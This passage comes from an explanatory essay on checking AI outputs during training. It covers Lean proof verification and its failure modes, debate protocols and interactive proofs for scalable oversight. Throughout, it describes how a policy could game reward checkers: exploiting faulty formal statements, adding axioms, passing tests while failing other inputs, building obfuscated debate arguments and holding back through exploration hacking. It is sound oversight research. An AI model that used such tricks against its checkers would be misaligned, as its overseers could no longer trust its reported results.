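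Some statements are long, however. Buzzard describes a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, that needs more than 10,000 lines of definitions beyond Lean's main library. For another theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions determine what the statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He considers the existence of a proof the best evidence that they are correct. This is reasonable for a theorem that lists every object of some kind, since leaving one out would make the theorem false and so unprovable. But a proof is weaker evidence against a definition that covers too much, because such a definition could make the theorem easier to prove. Training would favour such errors, because they let a policy earn rewards with less work.

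People can also be wrong about what a Lean file proves. OpenAI released 722 papers in October 2026, and Buzzard counted 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Novaknown's *Anthropic’s AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI also disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow certain algorithms must be, but that its Lean proof covered a weaker theorem than the one it had announced. Anthropic disproved the same hypothesis and disclosed that AI models, rather than a mechanical check, had compared its Lean proof with the printed one.

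*Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people often confuse: finding any proof of a formal statement that is already correct, and translating a whole written text into Lean without changing its meaning. The paper proves that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical language can be harder than any problem a computer can solve, and it gives examples of Lean proofs that don't follow the written arguments they are supposed to confirm.

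This is a serious problem for anyone checking whether a written argument is correct. It matters less for a reward checker when the policy's task is to prove a given formal statement, because any valid proof deserves the reward, even one that has little in common with the policy's written explanation. But training requires many problems, and people may not have time to read every formal statement. If another model translates the problems into formal statements, the policy could exploit that model's mistakes.

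### Extra axioms and faulty kernels

A Lean proof may use *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. Lean comes with a few standard ones, and users can add more. Mintpath's public repository *p-neq-np-lean* advertises a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP but adds two axioms, which it describes as classical results. At most, Lean confirms that the formal theorem holds if those two axioms are true. P versus NP is still an open problem. A policy that could add its own axioms could assume the theorem it was supposed to prove.

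Checkers can close this gap with an exact rule, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, tested seven small files, six of which contained tricks. Five of the six appeared to prove that 2 + 2 = 5, and the other appeared to prove that 1 is prime. All seven files produced Lean's success message. Listing the axioms exposed two of the tricks, which relied on an added axiom or an unfinished proof. Rechecking the proofs with the kernel exposed a third, which had skipped the kernel, much like the attack in Rajan's audit that switched off Lean's checking. The other three used misleading definitions and passed every automatic check, so only a reader could catch them.

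The same problems occur in software that people rely on. Symbolic Software (2026) examined a supposedly verified implementation of ML-KEM, an encryption standard, and reported an error that had been in its formal specification since August 2024. The proof that the code matched the specification would have run into the error, but the developers had told the proof system to accept that part without checking it, and their status page still listed it as verified.

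The kernel can also have defects. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the kernel had failed to check certain unused parts of a type definition. An invalid expression hidden there could lead to a proof of "False", from which every statement follows. Lean's developers posted a fix within an hour of the report.

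The false proof had also passed nanoda, an independent kernel written in another programming language, because the copy used was a week old and had an unrelated bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as evidence against keeping complete proofs for other programs to check. He wrote that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel missed. He prefers an older design that stores no proofs. It protects a small set of inference rules inside the programming language, and a program can create theorems only through those rules.

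Two days later, de Moura reported several more bugs that an OpenAI researcher had found in Lean's kernel with a specialised AI. nanoda caught all of them. This is good evidence for using a second kernel, although both need to be up to date. Stored proofs also help when the author may be hostile, because a checker can examine them in a separate process that the author can't alter.

The separation matters because bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) describes a bug in how Lean handled pieces of text. The bug made Lean mark a false, very short proof of Fermat's theorem as checked, though the kernel was not at fault.

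Since October 2026, users have been able to run one command that rechecks a proof with the official kernel and four others inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what a program can affect. One of these kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided a standard form of set theory is consistent. Anthropic's Claude wrote the kernel and this proof under close human supervision. De Moura notes that the compiler and other software con-leche runs on could still have bugs, so the developers also produced a version in another programming language. To pass both versions, a false proof would probably have to exploit a different fault in each.

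These precautions require a lot of computing resources for very large proofs. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has more than 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to process it. He succeeded on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. De Moura acknowledges that the current way of using outside kernels does not scale to projects of this size.

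Lean's mathematical rules give protection that doesn't depend on the policy's budget. If the implementation is faulty, the budget matters again, because a stronger policy may find bugs that a weaker one would miss. Proofs about the kernel reduce that risk much more convincingly than a record of failed attacks.

### Models that prove their own answers

With an exact checker, we can also know when to trust a model that is sometimes wrong. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a *self-proving model*, which gives an answer and then proves to a checker that the answer is right. It can do this by supplying a certificate or by answering the checker's questions in an interactive proof.

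Let F(x) be the correct answer to task x. The checker has soundness error s if, for every task x, every wrong answer y ≠ F(x) and every prover,

Pr[ the checker accepts (x, y) ] ≤ s.

This guarantee holds even if the prover knows exactly how the checker works and has unlimited computing power. In the greatest common divisor certificate, s is zero.

The guarantee about the trained model is weaker. The model is β-self-proving if the checker accepts its answers with probability at least β when tasks come from a particular distribution, such as the one used in training. A model could be 96% self-proving on typical tasks and fail on every task of some rare kind. When it gives a wrong answer on such a task, the checker still rejects with probability at least 1 − s, so we might get no usable answer but are unlikely to accept a wrong one.

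The checker accepts at least a fraction β of a β-self-proving model's answers, and at most a fraction s of all its answers are both wrong and accepted, so the model is correct with probability at least β − s. If β is 96% and s is 1%, at least 95% of the model's answers are correct. Amit and colleagues reached 96% in an experiment on greatest common divisors, according to papernotes' summary, *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*.

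They propose two ways to train such models. The model can imitate records of successful proofs, or it can try to convince the checker and learn from the attempts that succeed. They regard the now common reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a version of the second method. Their guarantee, however, requires a proof that the checker has a small soundness error. Many checkers used in practice, including ordinary test suites, have no such proof.

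### Why tests are not certificates

A unit test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the result with what the programmer expects. Passing shows that the program worked on that input. A suite of 10,000 tests covers 10,000 inputs, but a program that accepts 100 bytes has 256¹⁰⁰ possible inputs. A policy can therefore write a program that passes every test but fails on the other inputs.

A formal proof can cover every input. de Moura describes an AI-written Lean version of zlib, a widely used compression library. It passed its test suite and came with a proof that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it gives back the original. According to kirancodes.me, ten AI agents built the program and proved it correct without human direction.

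Even this theorem would be a poor reward on its own. A policy could satisfy it by writing a compressor and a decompressor that both return their input unchanged, which would never make a file smaller. A better specification would also require the output to follow the zlib format and limit its size. Tests remain useful, since running the program on a few ordinary files would quickly show that it compresses nothing.

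### How far exact checks extend

Many kinds of work can be checked exactly. In many searches for a schedule, a design or a mathematical object, a program can directly test whether a candidate meets the rules. Proof kernels can check a policy's proof of any theorem that people can state formally, including theorems about software. Amit and colleagues point out that interactive proofs extend checking to any yes-or-no question that a computer can decide with memory polynomial in the question's size, although the checker may then have a small chance of error.

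All of these methods require a formal description of success. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson calls this an obvious difficulty in using proof systems to control powerful AI. He asks how anyone could express "this AI will be nice and will do what I want" in mathematics, and suggests that this might be about 90% of the problem. Part of a task may still have an exact check. For example, a program can verify the calculations in a research paper even if it can't decide whether the paper asks a worthwhile question.

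When nobody can write an exact check, developers can train a model as the checker. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) explains that learning a perfectly sound checker, one that never accepts a wrong argument, can take a very large number of examples. Suppose we know that the right checker is one of a million candidates. Learning one that is usually right takes a number of examples roughly proportional to a measure of the candidates' complexity, which here is at most about 20. Learning a perfectly sound one may take a number proportional to the full million.

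A learned checker can avoid accepting bad answers by rejecting every uncertain case, but it may then reject much correct work. Balcan and colleagues show that allowing one more false acceptance during learning can sometimes prevent an arbitrarily large number of wrongful rejections. Developers who need a useful checker will be tempted to make that trade, and a policy in training could then learn to exploit the false acceptances.

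## The case for having two models argue before the checker

A reward checker that can't tell whether an answer is good may still be able to pick the winner of an argument about it. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving each question to two copies of the policy, which take turns making short statements about the right answer. The reward checker, usually a person or a model that imitates one, then picks a winner. One copy's gain is the other's loss, so each earns reward by exposing the other's mistakes. Papers on debate call the copies Alice and Bob, and the checker the *judge*.

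*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. Alice submits a large change to a program, and Bob claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. Alice traces the function step by step to defend it. Bob disputes a single step, a call to a software library. Alice cites the library's documentation, and Bob replies that the company runs a different version. A person can quickly check which version the company runs without understanding the rest of the code.

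A fixed checker falls further behind as training improves the policy, but the opponent in a debate improves too, because it is the same model. In *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen and Irving hope that debate protocols will give AI training provable guarantees under clear assumptions, as cryptographic protocols do for secure computer systems. Debate depends on the claim that telling a lie in a debate is harder than refuting one. Irving and colleagues considered this an empirical question, but they also had a theoretical argument for optimism.

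### Why checking the last move can be enough

Suppose Alice claims that this formula is true:

∃x ∀y ∃z [ (x = 1 or y = 1) and y ≠ z ]

Each letter stands for 0 or 1, ∃ means "there is", and ∀ means "for every". Alice chooses x and z, and Bob chooses y. Alice opens with x = 1. After Bob picks y, Alice sets z to the opposite of y. The judge puts the three numbers into the bracket and sees that both conditions hold. Alice can win whatever Bob does, which is what it means for the formula to be true.

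If the last symbol were ∀ instead of ∃, Bob would choose z. He could always make it equal to y, so the formula would be false and Alice would lose. A formula with 300 letters has 2³⁰⁰ possible games, but the judge checks only the one that Alice and Bob play.

Games like this cover every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer using memory polynomial in the question's length, however long it takes. Suppose Alice claims that a million-step computation ends in "yes". She states the contents of the computer's memory halfway through. Bob picks the half that he thinks contains an error, Alice states the contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After twenty rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Alice's claim can be written as a formula of the same kind: there is a midpoint such that, for either half, there is a midpoint,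 and so on.

With n rounds, the judge can settle a dispute about 2ⁿ steps. So, as Irving and colleagues prove, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time judge makes the right answer win under perfect play. Debate can't go beyond PSPACE, because a computer with polynomial memory can work through all the possible games one at a time. Together, these results give DEBATE = PSPACE. A checker that receives one certificate from one model can handle only problems in NP.

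In the theorem, Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Bob can pick the faulty half only if he knows what the memory should contain, which might require him to run the whole computation. Irving and colleagues presented the result as an analogy and didn't expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### An early test with handwritten digits

Language models in 2018 were too weak to argue in words, so Irving and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. For the judge, they trained a small neural network to recognize a digit from six random pixels, which it did correctly 59.4% of the time. One player argued for the correct digit and the other for a wrong digit, which it had to name in advance. They took turns revealing pixels, three each, and the judge chose whichever of the two digits fitted the six pixels better.

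With six pixels, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. With four, the judge was right 48.2% of the time alone and 85.2% after a debate. In these debates, the liar had to name its false digit in advance. When it could win by getting the judge to choose any wrong digit, the honest player's success rate fell to 74.4% with six pixels and 59.7% with four.

This was encouraging, but the debate results are not directly comparable with those of the judge working alone. The judge chose from ten digits when alone and only two in the main debates, although the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies worked. The players also used a search algorithm instead of learning to debate, and they could not lie about a pixel. The experiment therefore tested whether an honest player can overcome true evidence chosen to mislead, which is easier than overcoming false statements.

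### Human judgement as a black box

Most tasks that need a debate also need human judgement, such as deciding whether a study has a serious flaw. Nobody can write that judgement down as a formula, but we can ask people questions and use their answers. Complexity theorists model this with an *oracle*, a black box that answers any question in one step. A theorem *relativizes* if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle. Theorems about debate must relativize to apply to tasks that depend on human judgement.

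DEBATE = PSPACE relativizes. The bracket at the end of the formula can contain oracle queries, which the judge makes once Alice and Bob have chosen their values. The rest of the argument stays the same.

The best-known theorem about checking a single prover, IP = PSPACE, does not relativize. It shows that a polynomial-time checker can verify any answer in PSPACE by questioning one untrusted prover, with no opponent. The proof turns a logical formula into arithmetic, replacing "a and b" with a × b and "not a" with 1 − a. These give the usual results when a and b are 0 or 1, but the checker can also try other numbers, such as 17, which are very likely to expose a false claim. If the formula includes a question for a person, this method fails because the checker would need the person's answer to a question in which one bit is 17, and a bit can only be 0 or 1.

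*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that IP = PSPACE is false for computations with access to a black box, or oracle, as is the theorem that lets a checker verify a suitably encoded proof by reading only a few random bits of it. Having two provers compete gets around this problem, though *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops single-prover protocols for some computations with oracles.

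### Debating a complete argument

To remove the assumption of unlimited computing power, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed *doubly-efficient debate*. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which are questions for human judges. In the simplest version:

1. Alice writes out all T steps, predicting how a person would answer each question.
2. Bob names one step that he claims is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a person at most one question.

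For a task that takes T steps, the honest side needs about T log T steps, only slightly more. The judge's time grows only with the logarithm of T and the length of a single question. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the task is.

The guarantee needs no hardness assumption, so it holds even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. Bob has no wrong step to name if Alice is honest, but if she lies, an honest Bob can find a wrong step by redoing the work and point the judge to it. A random spot check would usually miss a single wrong step. The judge can bind Alice because Bob has the computing power to repeat the calculation, which the judge lacks.

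People don't all give the same answer, so the main theorem allows the oracle to answer "yes" with some probability. Suppose Alice is reviewing research on whether caffeine helps students learn. She leaves out a study, predicting that three-quarters of reviewers would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob objects, the judge asks a sample of people about the study, and Alice wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to three-quarters.

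The number of answers needed grows with K², where K measures how strongly a small shift in human answers can affect the final result. If a task succeeds only when 1,000 separate judgements all come out as "yes", and each has a 99.9% chance of doing so, the task succeeds 37% of the time. At 99.8%, it succeeds 14% of the time. A shift of 0.1 percentage points moves the result by 23 points, so K is at least 230 and K² is above 50,000. Asking all 1,000 questions would take fewer answers. Even when K is 1, the published protocol needs roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step, so a constant number of judgements can still be large.

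Alice must also write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why this may be impractical. A policy might solve a problem in 1,000 steps using shortcuts it learned in training, but justifying each shortcut to a person might take another 1,000 steps. The full argument would then have a million steps. Alice could instead write the 1,000 short steps, let Bob pick one, and expand only that one, for a total of 2,000. This is *recursive debate*, and it works only if Bob can tell which step to pick.

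### Flaws that nobody can find

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often prevent this by making an *obfuscated argument*. Both sides know that such an argument contains an error, but neither can find it.

Suppose N is the product of two large secret primes. A fast test shows that N is not prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors. Alice nevertheless claims that N is prime. She divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of N into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of N. Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but finding out which would help him factor N. If he guesses, he will probably pick a true claim and lose.

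In this debate, the difficulty of factoring helps Alice cheat, because the honest side has to solve the factoring problem while she can write her false argument in a few seconds. In Rabin's signature scheme, the same difficulty protects the bank because the forger has to solve the problem.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would defeat debate in practice, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They also describe a more general method. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false. She then claims "A is true" and "if A is true, F is true". Exactly one of these claims is false, and which one depends on whether A is true. Alice can split each claim again in a similar way. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, so a judge who checks one at random will almost certainly find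 nothing wrong.

The problem came up when Barnes and Christiano had people debate physics questions in front of judges who knew less physics. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they studied.

The judge can't reject every long argument, because honest arguments can also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest critic can insist that a sound argument of 1,000 steps contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws, either because it is short or because its conclusion would be wrong only if many steps were wrong. Under this restriction, debate between debaters with limited computing power covers roughly the problems whose full proofs they could write out for a randomized checker, far fewer than PSPACE contains.

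*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests a way to make cryptography help the honest debater again. Bob could create a similar problem whose answer he already knows and challenge Alice to solve it. In the factoring case, he could multiply two primes of his own and ask Alice which range contains one of them. If she can't answer, she has no good basis for her claims about N. This works only for some kinds of problem, because Bob can't always create a similar problem together with its solution.

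### Putting odds on the flaw

*Prover-estimator debate*, the protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation*, removes the need for Bob to find the flaw. He only has to say how likely each claim is to be true:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question and splits her argument into a few subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives probabilities for the subclaims.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
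4. Alice splits this subclaim further, and Bob gives probabilities for the new parts. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim from the one Bob gave before, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she got the direction wrong.
5. The process repeats until the last round, when a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities.

Alice also gets an initial reward if her answer agrees with Bob's first estimate.

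In the factoring example, Bob gives each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and bets that 90% is too low. If the debate then reveals the truth, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so she breaks even on average. To do better, she would need to know where the factor is, which means the liar now has to do the factoring.

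Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every possible Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't beat by more than a small average amount, and that this Bob needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. The proof doesn't depend on factoring or any other problem being hard. If Alice had a fast way to factor, Bob could use it too. The definition of binding requires a developer to know the policy's budget t, but here the developer only has to know that Bob's budget is sufficiently larger than Alice's, which seems much easier to arrange.

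However, the multiple can be large. The bound on Bob's work contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so it shows that a good enough Bob exists but not that training would find him.

Alice also needs a reason to tell the truth. If Bob gives one of her true claims a low probability, she can pursue it until Bob contradicts himself or a person contradicts him. Later rounds carry larger rewards, which make up for anything she lost earlier. But Bob can sometimes hide his error by spreading it out. Suppose Alice's claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, and they are. Bob can give each a 93% chance and assume that at most one is false. The chance that something is wrong is then 70%, so the whole claim gets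 30%, although he is only seven points off on each subclaim. In the next round he can spread each seven-point error over ten more subclaims in the same way.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has probability at most ε of being judged wrongly, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10.

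Now suppose Alice claims that most studies support a drug, and two-thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, at least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong. If each has at most a 1% chance of being wrong, the majority has at most a 4% chance of being overturned, even if the errors are correlated. This argument has ρ = 4. Bob can't cast much doubt on the conclusion without being noticeably wrong about some studies.

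Stability also determines how many debates training requires. With ten subclaims per round and five rounds, the full argument has 100,000 parts. To get a useful training signal, developers would need to run about 1,000 debates when ρ is 4. When ρ is 10, they would need about 100,000, as many as the argument has parts, so debate would save nothing.

An honest Alice with an unstable argument may lose, but instability doesn't help a dishonest Alice win. The protocol is therefore safe without stability, though not very useful. Mathematical proofs usually depend on every step, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having models prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and using debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

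The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later became co-authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected text dates from July 2026. Under the new theorem, Alice answers nearly all questions from the training distribution correctly if she settles on her best strategy given that Bob will respond well to it. This guarantee covers average performance, so the judge can still reward the wrong side on any single question.

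Barnes doubted that the protocol settled the original problem. Commenting on *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving's (2025) summary of the work, she praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of obfuscated arguments. She argued that a judge could always stay safe by ignoring any argument that might be obfuscated. The hard part was accepting good arguments that look like bad ones, and prover-estimator debate still rejects those when they are unstable. She seems right about what remains open, but the protocol does allow a judge to accept stable arguments that are too long to check in full.

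### Equal debaters and a competent judge

All versions of debate assume that Bob is roughly as capable as Alice. Irving and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob couldn't refute. They proposed using the same model for both, and perhaps letting each see the other's internal calculations. In the discussion with Barnes and others, Irving said the approach needs some guarantee that Bob knows what Alice knows.

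Equal ability is not enough if making a convincing argument is easier than refuting one. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) is optimistic about debate only if models get better at refuting arguments as they get better at making them. Prover-estimator debate relaxes this condition because Bob can win by giving sensible probabilities without finding a refutation.

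A capable Bob might also hold back, avoiding certain good strategies, such as a strong counterargument, so that training never reinforces them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) calls this *exploration hacking* and acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to rule it out. One partial test for Alice is to keep her fixed and train Bob further against her. If her reward barely falls, she was probably not holding back.

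In their sketch of how developers might use debate despite its imperfections, a policy does AI research in an offline data centre. It works for about twelve hours and sends back a paper, and then the developers reset the data centre. Debate keeps the share of wrong outputs below some level ε, and training continues during use so that this share doesn't grow. The setting must also be one where a few errors can't cause a disaster. The developers run several debates on the final paper and use it only if it passes every one.

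The judge is another weak point. Random mistakes tend to average out over training, but systematic ones don't. If people always find optimistic claims more believable, Alice can learn to make optimistic claims. Irving replies that this is a separate problem from whether debate can reproduce, with less work, the result of a person checking every part of the full argument. Even if debate does that, bias can keep the full argument from leading to the truth. He adds that AI safety research is a risky case, because people like to believe that new safety methods will work.

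Early experiments suggest that debate can help. Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reports that debate reduced a policy's exploitation of a model judge on mathematics tasks. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, found a benefit only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

Some knowledge may be impossible to defend in a debate. Buhl and colleagues cite research taste, which people learn from many examples and can't easily turn into a chain of reasons. They don't think anyone can yet make a strong case for a system's safety from their sketch, though they expect better protocols and better human input to strengthen it.

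## The case for making one untrusted model prove its answer

Debate needs a second, about equally capable model that tries to expose the first model's lies. Developers who trust none of their models may not have such a model. Since the mid-1980s, cryptographers have studied how a weak party can question a single powerful party that may be lying, and they have strong methods for checking ordinary computations this way. In 2026, a few of them began adapting these methods to tasks that depend on human judgement.

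### How random questions catch a lie

An *interactive proof* is an exchange between a *prover*, which claims that a statement is true, and a *verifier*, which asks questions and then accepts or rejects. In AI training, the policy would be the prover and the reward checker would be the verifier. The exchange has to meet two conditions:

- *Completeness*: if the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
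- *Soundness*: if the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier with probability above the soundness error δ.

The probability is over the verifier's random choices, so the bound holds for each false statement, including one that a policy found by long search.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, mention Freivalds' check of a matrix product, a simple example of a random test. Suppose A and B are matrices (grids of numbers) with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and the policy claims that their product is C. Multiplying A and B by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The checker instead picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r, which takes about three million multiplications.

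If C has a single wrong entry, say in column 8, the comparison fails whenever the eighth number in r is 1, which happens half the time. Several wrong entries in the same row can cancel each other out, but only for at most half of the possible lists. Twenty repetitions therefore bring the soundness error below one in a million.

A checker that recomputed one random entry of C would find a single wrong entry only once in a million tries. Freivalds' check is far more sensitive because every entry of C affects the comparison. Longer interactive proofs use similar random combinations over many rounds, and each answer from the prover reduces the claim to a smaller one. *How to Avoid Debate* relies on a protocol of this kind in which the checker's time depends mainly on the input's length and the computation's *depth* (the longest chain of steps that must happen one after another), and much less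 on the total number of steps.

The policy must commit to C before it receives r. Otherwise it could put all its errors in the columns of C that r multiplies by zero, and the check would miss them.

### Statistical and computational soundness

Freivalds' check, like any unpredictable spot check, works even if the policy has unlimited computing power. This property is called *statistical soundness*, and it needs no hardness assumption. *Computational soundness* holds only against provers with limited computing power, and it depends on some problem being hard for them. Under the definition of binding, statistical soundness gives the same δ for every budget t, whereas computational soundness gives a small δ only for budgets too small to solve the hard problem.

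Computational soundness is weaker, but it allows more efficient protocols. Many of them use a *commitment*, which fixes the policy's answers without requiring it to send them all to the checker. Suppose the policy has a list of 2²⁰ answers, about a million. It uses a hash function to compute a 256-bit fingerprint of each answer. It then pairs neighbouring fingerprints, computes a new fingerprint of each pair, and repeats. After twenty rounds of pairing, one fingerprint remains, called the *root*, which the policy sends to the checker.

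The checker can later ask for any entry. The policy sends the entry and the twenty neighbouring fingerprints on its path to the root (640 bytes in total), and the checker recomputes the path. To change an entry after sending the root, the policy would need a *collision*, two different inputs with the same fingerprint. If the hash function is well designed, nobody knows a feasible way to find one.

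Tools like these let a weak checker verify very long computations if every step follows a fixed program. Blockchains already use such proofs.

### Why human judgement is an obstacle

When some steps of a task need a person's judgement, complexity theorists treat the person as an oracle, as they do in debate. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025), in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, proved that no single-prover protocol works for every computation that consults an oracle if the protocol's checker asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation might. (ROM stands for "random oracle model", in which the oracle's answers are random but fixed.)

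The proof uses the idea that two oracles that differ in one random place look the same to anyone who asks only a few questions. Suppose a computation asks a million yes-or-no questions and outputs "yes" only if every answer is "yes", but one answer, in a random place, is "no". A cheating policy can run the honest prover's program but replace that "no" with "yes". It then sends the same messages an honest prover would send if every answer were "yes", and completeness requires the checker to accept those.

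The checker can notice the lie only by asking the oracle that one question, and the policy's messages contain no hint about which question it is. A checker that asks 1,000 questions has a 0.1% chance of finding it.

Cryptography can't prevent this, because the policy can tell the lie by changing one answer, without solving a hard problem. Barbara and colleagues show that the impossibility therefore holds even for protocols with many rounds of questions and even if the checker needs only computational soundness.

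In a debate, an honest opponent could point to the false answer. Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, found a similar advantage of two provers over one when a checker has to choose the more accurate of two AI models. Finding the true answer for one case may take an expensive experiment, such as producing a protein in a laboratory. With two competing provers, one of them honest, the checker needs only one true answer to choose a model whose error is close to the better model's. To do about as well with a single prover, it would need the true answers for almost all possible cases.

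### Computations that tolerate wrong answers

In the million-question example, one wrong answer changes the output. *How to Avoid Debate* considers computations without this weakness. A computation is *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong.

Suppose 1,000 reviewers vote on a proposal, which passes if more than half say yes. If 700 say yes, the result survives 199 changed votes, so it tolerates errors in 19.9% of the votes. If 501 say yes, a single changed vote overturns it.

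When later questions depend on earlier answers, one wrong answer can lead to a completely different set of later questions. The definition then counts only the answers that are wrong for the questions actually asked.

For robust computations, the paper's fastest protocol has four steps:

1. The policy runs the whole computation, records every question and answer, and sends the root of a hash tree built from this record.
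2. The policy proves that it knows a record with this root, and that the computation, given the recorded answers, asks the recorded questions and produces the claimed output.
3. The checker picks 2/ε entries at random, and the policy reveals them.
4. The checker puts those questions to the oracle and accepts if all the answers match.

The second step uses a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992. It needs no human judgements because the committed record supplies every answer, so the rest is an ordinary computation.

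A few checks are enough. If ε is 10%, a wrong output from the policy means that more than 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, since the computation would have given the right output with fewer errors. With 20 questions, the checker has at most a 0.9²⁰ chance, or about 12%, of missing every wrong answer. The paper's bound for one run is looser, at 50%, because it allows for the cryptographic steps, and repeated runs reduce it. The checker needs 20 questions per run whether the record has a thousand entries or a billion.

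The table shows the paper's four main results, without constants and logarithmic factors. In the table, n is the length of the input, ℓ is the number of questions in the full computation, D is the depth of that computation, and d is the number of rounds of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers. The protocols with statistical soundness have a soundness error of 2^−σ.

| Soundness | Requirement | Later questions may depend on earlier answers | Checker's time | Questions to the oracle |
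|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical | ε-robust computation | No | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σ/ε |
| Statistical | ε-robust computation | Yes | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | σd/ε |
| Computational | ε-robust computation | Yes | 1/ε + n | 1/ε |
| Computational | Low-degree oracle | Yes | n | 1 |

Statistical soundness requires much more computing time from the checker. With a million questions, a depth of 100 and ε at 1%, the term εℓD is a million, whereas 1/ε is 100. When later questions depend on earlier answers, part of the extra time comes from replacing the hash tree with *checksums*, short summaries based on error-correcting codes. Two different records can't have the same checksum if both are close to the correct record, so the policy can't switch between them, however much computing power it has. But a checksum must be longer to distinguish records with more errors, so its length grows with εℓ.

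The protocol in the last row requires the oracle to be a *low-degree polynomial*, a formula built from additions and a limited number of multiplications. It doesn't need a robust computation. The policy commits to one polynomial that encodes all its questions and another that encodes all the answers. The checker picks a random point and uses a single oracle query to test whether the two polynomials match there. Two different polynomials of degree k can agree on at most k points. If k is a million and there are 2¹²⁸ possible points, a false record passes with probability about 2^−108, provided the policy can't break the commitment.

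This could work for databases, because any database can be turned into such a polynomial. But the random point will almost never correspond to a real entry. The polynomial's value there generally depends on the whole database, so someone the checker trusts would have to compute it. A person can't answer a question at such a point.

### Restoring a saved state

Most cryptographic protocols assume that the prover runs on its own computer. An AI developer usually controls the computer that runs the policy, so the developer can save the policy's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask a different question. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, call a protocol that uses this ability a *rewindable interactive proof*.

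Restoring the policy to a saved state can replace a commitment. Suppose the checker needs entries 5 and 80 of the policy's record. If the policy hasn't committed to the record, it can make up an entry 80 that fits its answer for entry 5. But if the checker restores the policy to a state saved before the first question, the policy has to answer the second without access to the first.

The policy's saved state includes its random number generator, so it fixes the reply the policy would give to each possible question. This is equivalent to the policy having written down all its replies in advance, so cheating in this setting is no easier than submitting a false written record.

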